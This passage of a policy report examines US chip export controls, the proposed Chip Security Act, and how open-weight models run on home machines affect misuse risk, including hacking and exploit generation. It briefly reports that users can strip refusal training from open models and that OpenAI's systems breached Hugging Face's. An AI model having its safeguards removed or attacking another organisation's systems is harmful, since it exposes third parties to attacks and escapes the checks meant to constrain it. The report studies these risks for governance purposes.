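An older limit, in entry 4A003, applies to complete computers with an "adjusted peak performance" above 70 weighted teraflops. This measures the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulations need, while language models work with much shorter numbers. The most powerful CPU server among the documented builds, ServeTheHome's with two EPYC 9965s, is below this limit too. Its processors can do at most about 45 trillion 64-bit operations a second, and the official weighting reduces that figure further. A computer that belongs to no stricter entry usually falls under 4A994, which again has only anti-terrorism controls.

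Other restrictions depend on the buyer or the purpose rather than the product:

- **Listed organisations.** The Bureau keeps an Entity List of companies and institutions. For some of them, exporters need a licence for every item under US export jurisdiction, which can include an ordinary computer.
- **Military users.** Section 744.17 of the regulations restricts general-purpose microprocessors for military uses and users in certain countries. It starts at 5 billion operations a second, which every processor in these machines exceeds by a factor of a thousand or more.
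- **Weapons programmes.** Further sections cover nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons.

Separate sanctions on Russia and Belarus also restrict many products that the chip thresholds don't cover. The same Mac Studio can therefore be unrestricted for one foreign customer and require a licence for another.

### Proposals to verify where chips are

An export licence controls where a chip first goes, but the buyer may later move it. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to check whether exported chips have reached barred destinations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* links it to a congressional committee's conclusion that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its model.

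Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements from the company and signals from the chip itself as ways to verify a chip's location. In the last method, a server in a known place sends a message and measures how long the chip takes to answer. If the answer arrives within one millisecond, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away, because light can't make a longer round trip in that time. The answer also needs protection against forgery, for example with a secret key inside the chip.

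The industry disagrees about whether this would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had assured him privately that the company could do it. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

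*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version of the bill, which would give the Commerce Department one year after enactment to require a security mechanism on covered products sent abroad. The department could choose the method, so the bill doesn't guarantee that every chip would report its position. Officials would have another year to finish assessing stronger mechanisms, and up to two more years to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026, the first requirement could take until December 2027 and the stronger ones until about the end of 2030.

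Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill allows "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be unannounced. An owner who knew the date could move illegally held chips before the inspectors arrived. The objection is sound if inspections are the only check, but the department could require surprise visits or combine inspections with signals from the chips.

#### The position in December 2026

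The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026, but its chances had improved. On December 3 Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and Eastland reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed. Two other measures would go in with it:

- The AI Overwatch Act concerns chip sales to China. As Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, describes the version introduced in the House, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could block them by passing a resolution.
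- The Match Act would restrict exports of the equipment that makes chips.

Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill. Congress has passed one every year for half a century, but Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called this bill's future uncertain because the parties disagreed over military spending and Iran, and control of Congress was about to change.

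A rule in force since November 19 extends the controls to some uses of chips abroad. Kasanmascheff reports that exporters now need licences for certain shipments to foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. An operator can also need a licence to start serving such a customer with covered chips it already has. The rule is aimed at large shared facilities, and someone running one answer at a time on a home server hardly supplies significant computing power.

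#### Which products the bill would cover

The Chip Security Act would apply to a "covered integrated circuit product", which the version introduced in May 2025 defined mainly through 3A090, 4A090 and related entries. If the final version keeps that definition, it would not cover Macs or EPYC processors, however much memory they have. This scope is much narrower than the goal Senator Elizabeth Warren described, which was to tag "any chip that leaves the United States".

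It is less clear whether graphics cards are covered. The RTX 5090 is a gaming product but exceeds the 4,800 limit, so a definition that refers to the entry without further exceptions could cover it. An exported server with two of these cards would then need a security mechanism for the cards, but not for the processors or the hundreds of gigabytes of memory that hold the model.

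## What the machines show about the reach of chip controls

Export controls apply to chips, but once a developer has released a model's weights, anyone can copy them and run the model on hardware that no authority registers. In late 2026, that hardware costs from roughly $4,500 for an old server that runs R1 to $22,299 for a new 512-gigabyte Mac. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues against restricting open models, describes a gap in rules based on computing power, which work well for companies that train the most advanced models but are less effective for small open models on consumer hardware. Home servers and Macs extend that gap to some of the largest open models.

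A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that developers permanently lose these options when they release the weights. Users can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported in June 2026 that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy it was to get around GLM-5.2's safeguards.

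How much the gap matters depends on how capable the open models are and how much damage one slow copy can do.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. Its index combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch took the best open model available and found the last date when the overall leader was not significantly better. This test is generous because an open model counts as level even if it wins only 5 percent of simulated comparisons. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag was six months.

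The true gap is probably larger. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more for the public ones, and that companies with closed models don't always release their best ones. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest, which would make it nearly eight months instead of four. Some of that difference may come from outside providers running the open models badly.

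Most tests of particular skills also give longer lags. The autumn results in the table come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its research on the subject.

| Test | Date | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | May 2026 | best available each day | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, attack on a simulated network | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | almost 7 months |
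| Epoch AI, furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | not stated | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking index | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by the summer. Epoch's October result makes it less clear that the gap is still closing. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. A home user is a little further behind, because a 512-gigabyte Mac can run GLM-5.3 only at about 4 bits per weight.

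Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models that fit on one gaming card lag 6 to 12 months behind the leading models. The average lag was 6 to 7 months on three measures and 12 on the fourth, which ranks models by users' preferences. Epoch considered only models of up to about 40 billion parameters that fit entirely in the card's memory, so the estimate doesn't cover hybrid servers. Epoch warns that small models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, which would make the real lag longer.

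The open models of 2026 can also do more useful work than R1 could. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. "Nobody" is an exaggeration, but the owner of a large machine now has a much more capable assistant than Carrigan had.

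### The difference in scale

Chip controls aim mainly at training and large-scale use, and home machines are very bad at both. The table shows how much text different machines can generate with R1 when running nonstop.

| Machine | Tokens a second | Tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| Carrigan's server | 7 | 600,000 |
| M3 Ultra | 17.5 | 1.5 million |
| Two EPYC 9355s with RTX 5090s | 28 | 2.4 million |
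| Server with eight Nvidia H200s (estimate) | 6,600 | 570 million |
| Nvidia GB300 system | 133,000 | 11.5 billion |

The GB300 figure multiplies the 3,400 simultaneous requests in SemiAnalysis' test by 39 tokens a second each. The H200 estimate assumes 256 conversations of 4,000 tokens. At each step the server then reads nearly all of the 8-bit model and 72 gigabytes of cache, 743 gigabytes in total:

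743 GB / (8 × 4,800 GB a second) ≈ 19.35 milliseconds  
256 tokens / 19.35 milliseconds ≈ 13,200 tokens a second

The table uses half of this, since real machines rarely come close to their ceilings. On that estimate, the eight-GPU server produces as much text as 950 servers like Carrigan's. Matching the GB300 system would take about 5,800 M5 Ultras, at a cost of nearly $130 million. Having each Mac answer several users at once might cut that by half or a little more. A government or company that wants to use AI on a large scale can't get around the controls by buying desktop computers.

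Training is even further out of reach. Epoch's table of models gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-V3. An M3 Ultra does at most 26 trillion operations a second:

3.3 × 10²⁴ / (26 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.27 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 4,000 years

Training the model on an M5 Ultra would take about 930 years. Both figures assume that the chip always runs at full speed. Training also takes several times as much memory as running the model. Finishing in two months would take about 24,500 M3 Ultras and a much faster connection between them than Thunderbolt.

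Every large model on a home machine was trained in someone else's data centre. If chip controls delay a Chinese developer's next model, they also delay the day when anyone can download it. This is the best reply to the claim that home machines make the controls pointless, but it does not apply to models that are already public.

### Harms that need one copy and harms that need thousands

Someone who wants dangerous technical advice needs only a few good answers. An answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes 24 minutes on Carrigan's server, so the server's slowness does not prevent this misuse. The danger depends on what the model knows and whether the person can get the materials and equipment.

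Hacking takes more text, and AISI's tests give an idea of how much. AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at a short task and 100 million for each attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Suppose that 90 percent of these tokens come from the cache, 9 percent are new input and 1 percent are output. An M3 Ultra running GLM-5 reads about 120 tokens a second and writes 13 with a prompt of 16,000 tokens:

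| | New input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short task, one attempt | 31 minutes | 32 minutes | about 1 hour |
| Network attack, one run | 21 hours | 21 hours | about 42 hours |

The real times would be longer, because an agent's text often grows well beyond 16,000 tokens. Even so, a model running on one Mac could attack one target over several days, though it might not get far. GLM-5.2 kept pace with a leading closed model up to step 11 of the 32-step network attack and then stalled, even though the simulated network had no defenders.

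Some attacks must be ready before a software update blocks them. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. At Doubleword's prices for the model, $1,000 buys about 230 million tokens of output or 710 million of input. An M3 Ultra would need nearly seven months to generate that much output, or more than two months to process that much input. The browser update would probably arrive long before then. A data centre can work faster than a single Mac by splitting the search among many copies of the model.

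Controls on data-centre chips can restrict uses that need many fast copies of a model, such as attacking thousands of organisations at once, monitoring a whole population's messages or running a large automated research programme. Mass fraud also needs volume, but it does not need a very capable model. Carrigan's server could write about 1,200 messages of 500 tokens a day, but a fraudster would do better with a small model on a gaming card.

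Misusing an open model costs less through an API than on home hardware. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token API run costs $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. For a wrongdoer, the main advantage of owning the machine is that no provider sees the prompts.

### Larger models and dearer memory

The largest open models are moving out of most hobbyists' reach. R1 ran at its original precision on a $6,000 server. The complete Kimi K3 would just fit on either a server with 24 memory modules of 64 gigabytes each, which would cost about $50,000 at late-2026 contract prices for memory, or four M5 Ultras, which would cost $89,000. A company or a well-funded criminal group can still afford either option.

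But smaller models catch up quickly. On Epoch's index, the May 2025 version of R1 scores 142.2. Two months later Alibaba released a version of Qwen3-235B that scores 145.8 with about a third of R1's parameters. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which scores 140.8 with less than a fifth of them. The margins of error overlap, so the three models are roughly level. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, which runs at 3 bits on a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory, continues the trend if the company's own tests are right.

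Ahmad Osman forecasts that a single RTX 5090 will run a model as good as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, about a year and a half after the original (AI Engineer, 2026). This is one speaker's guess. Epoch puts the lag behind the closed frontier at 6 to 12 months, which would make his forecast look cautious, but Epoch's figure comes from simpler tests than the long tasks that GLM-5.2 handles.

The best open models are getting more expensive to run, while any given level of ability is getting cheaper. Larger models and more expensive memory would keep a dangerous ability out of homes for perhaps a year or two.

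### What governance writers expect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes the same pattern in training. Better chips and algorithms have two effects. The access effect lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance. For example, the cost of training one kind of image classifier fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The performance effect lets those who spend the most reach new levels of performance. Large companies therefore tend to discover dangerous abilities first, and others acquire them later. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing large computing clusters addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time", and that society should use this time to prepare.

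Releasing a model's weights lets other people have it sooner, because they no longer have to train it themselves. Pilz and colleagues call this spread irreversible. They hope that large companies can defend against weaker models by running better ones or more copies, and the difference in scale supports this hope. But they warn that more copies may not help where attack is much easier than defence, which may include biotechnology. One slow copy could also do the most harm in those areas.

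*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) is more reassuring about open models. If models improve mainly by reasoning for longer, the user has to pay for the extra computing each time, which makes open models less useful and also less dangerous. On home machines, for example, a long chain of reasoning already takes many minutes.

The same change weakens rules based on training. Heim, one of the authors of the diffusion paper, and Leonie Koessler had defended training thresholds as a way to single out the few potentially dangerous models. Ord replies that a user can make up for less training with more reasoning. He suggests a rule of thumb:

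effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

A model trained with 10²⁴ operations, below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, would perform like one trained with nearly 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times the usual computing to answer.

These two arguments conflict for someone who has a single important task and plenty of time. An M3 Ultra can write 500,000 tokens, a thousand times the length of a 500-token answer, in eight hours, and ten times as many in a little over three days. By Ord's formula, the eight hours are equivalent to over 100 times more training, if the model can make use of them. Ord says that many techniques stop helping long before that, though companies were quickly improving them. His reassurance therefore applies much less to a patient person with one harmful aim than to people who use a model heavily every day. His scenario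 also assumes that training stays near GPT-4's scale, but Epoch roughly estimates that GPT-5 took about three times as much computing to train as GPT-4.

*Beyond Training* (2026) keeps training thresholds as a first filter for capable models, but finds that none of the existing rules it compares places obligations on inference. The filter also misses several models that people run at home. Epoch lists DeepSeek-V3 at 3.3 × 10²⁴ training operations and Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10²⁴, both below the EU threshold. GPT-4 is above the threshold at 2.1 × 10²⁵, but scores 22 points lower than Kimi K2.5 on Epoch's index.

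#### A treaty that counts chips

The strictest of these proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would move AI chips into monitored facilities in stages, starting on the first day with clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip with a TPP of about 15,800. The draft lists cluster sizes down to 16 and 1 H100-equivalents, and registration appears to be required from 16.

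The table converts home machines into these units. For the Macs, it counts only the GPU as an AI chip. For the other machines, it counts all the main processors, though the treaty might not.

| Machine | TPP | H100-equivalents | Machines needed to reach 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with two EPYC 9334s | 256 | 0.016 | 990 |
| M3 Ultra | 416 | 0.026 | 610 |
| M5 Ultra | 1,790 | 0.11 | 140 |
| Four linked M5 Ultras | 7,160 | 0.45 | 35 |
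| Two EPYC 9355s with two RTX 5090s | 13,980 | 0.88 | 18 |

None of these machines reaches even one H100-equivalent, although four linked M5 Ultras have enough memory for the complete Kimi K3. This makes sense for a treaty meant to prevent training, since a cluster of 16 H100s would need almost seven years at full speed to repeat V3's training. The draft treaty would stop new frontier models from appearing, but people could keep running the ones they had already downloaded.

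### What could reach the machines

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer control who uses the model. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with selected security partners. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using the models that are best at hacking. A delay gives defenders time to use the new model to find and fix weaknesses, but two weeks is short compared with the six or seven months by which GLM-5.3 trailed the closed models.

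Restricting releases also has drawbacks. AISI lists private hosting, safety research and protection from a provider's changes among the benefits of open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, to help defend itself when OpenAI's systems breached Hugging Face's. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because criminals change their methods within a week and hospitals can't adapt that fast. Both could be right, since Hugging Face has engineers who can set up a defence quickly and most hospitals don't.

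Most of the largest open models come from Chinese companies, which the US government can't order to keep their weights private. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models apparently doesn't cover open ones. An agreement between the US and Chinese governments could do more, but it would only affect future releases.

Memory is the part these machines need most, and three companies make most of it, so a government could in theory restrict its sale. This would work on hobbyists, since the memory shortage has already made a new server like Carrigan's about four times as expensive. But businesses use the same modules in ordinary servers, used ones are easy to buy, and smaller models keep reducing the amount needed. A restriction would hurt hospitals and universities long before it hurt a determined criminal.

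Lowering the existing chip thresholds would restrict gaming cards before it affected the machines used for home inference. An RTX 4080 gaming card has a TPP of 3,120, more than seven times that of an M3 Ultra and twelve times that of two EPYC 9334s. A limit on memory bandwidth alone would also restrict gaming cards first, because an RTX 5090 reads its memory about twice as fast as the M3 Ultra or the two EPYCs. A rule aimed at home inference would have to set thresholds for both memory capacity and bandwidth, such as 400 gigabytes and 400 gigabytes a second. That rule would cover the largest Macs and Carrigan's server, but also many ordinary business servers. It would still miss the $2,000 EPYC machine, whose memory is too slow.

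Governments can also restrict the other things an attacker would need and protect likely targets. Pilz and colleagues suggest controls on laboratory equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which work the same way whether the attacker got advice from a model in a data centre or on a desktop. AISI advises organisations to improve their basic security before open models catch up. These measures look more promising than any limit on hardware for preventing the harms that one patient person could cause with a single slow machine.
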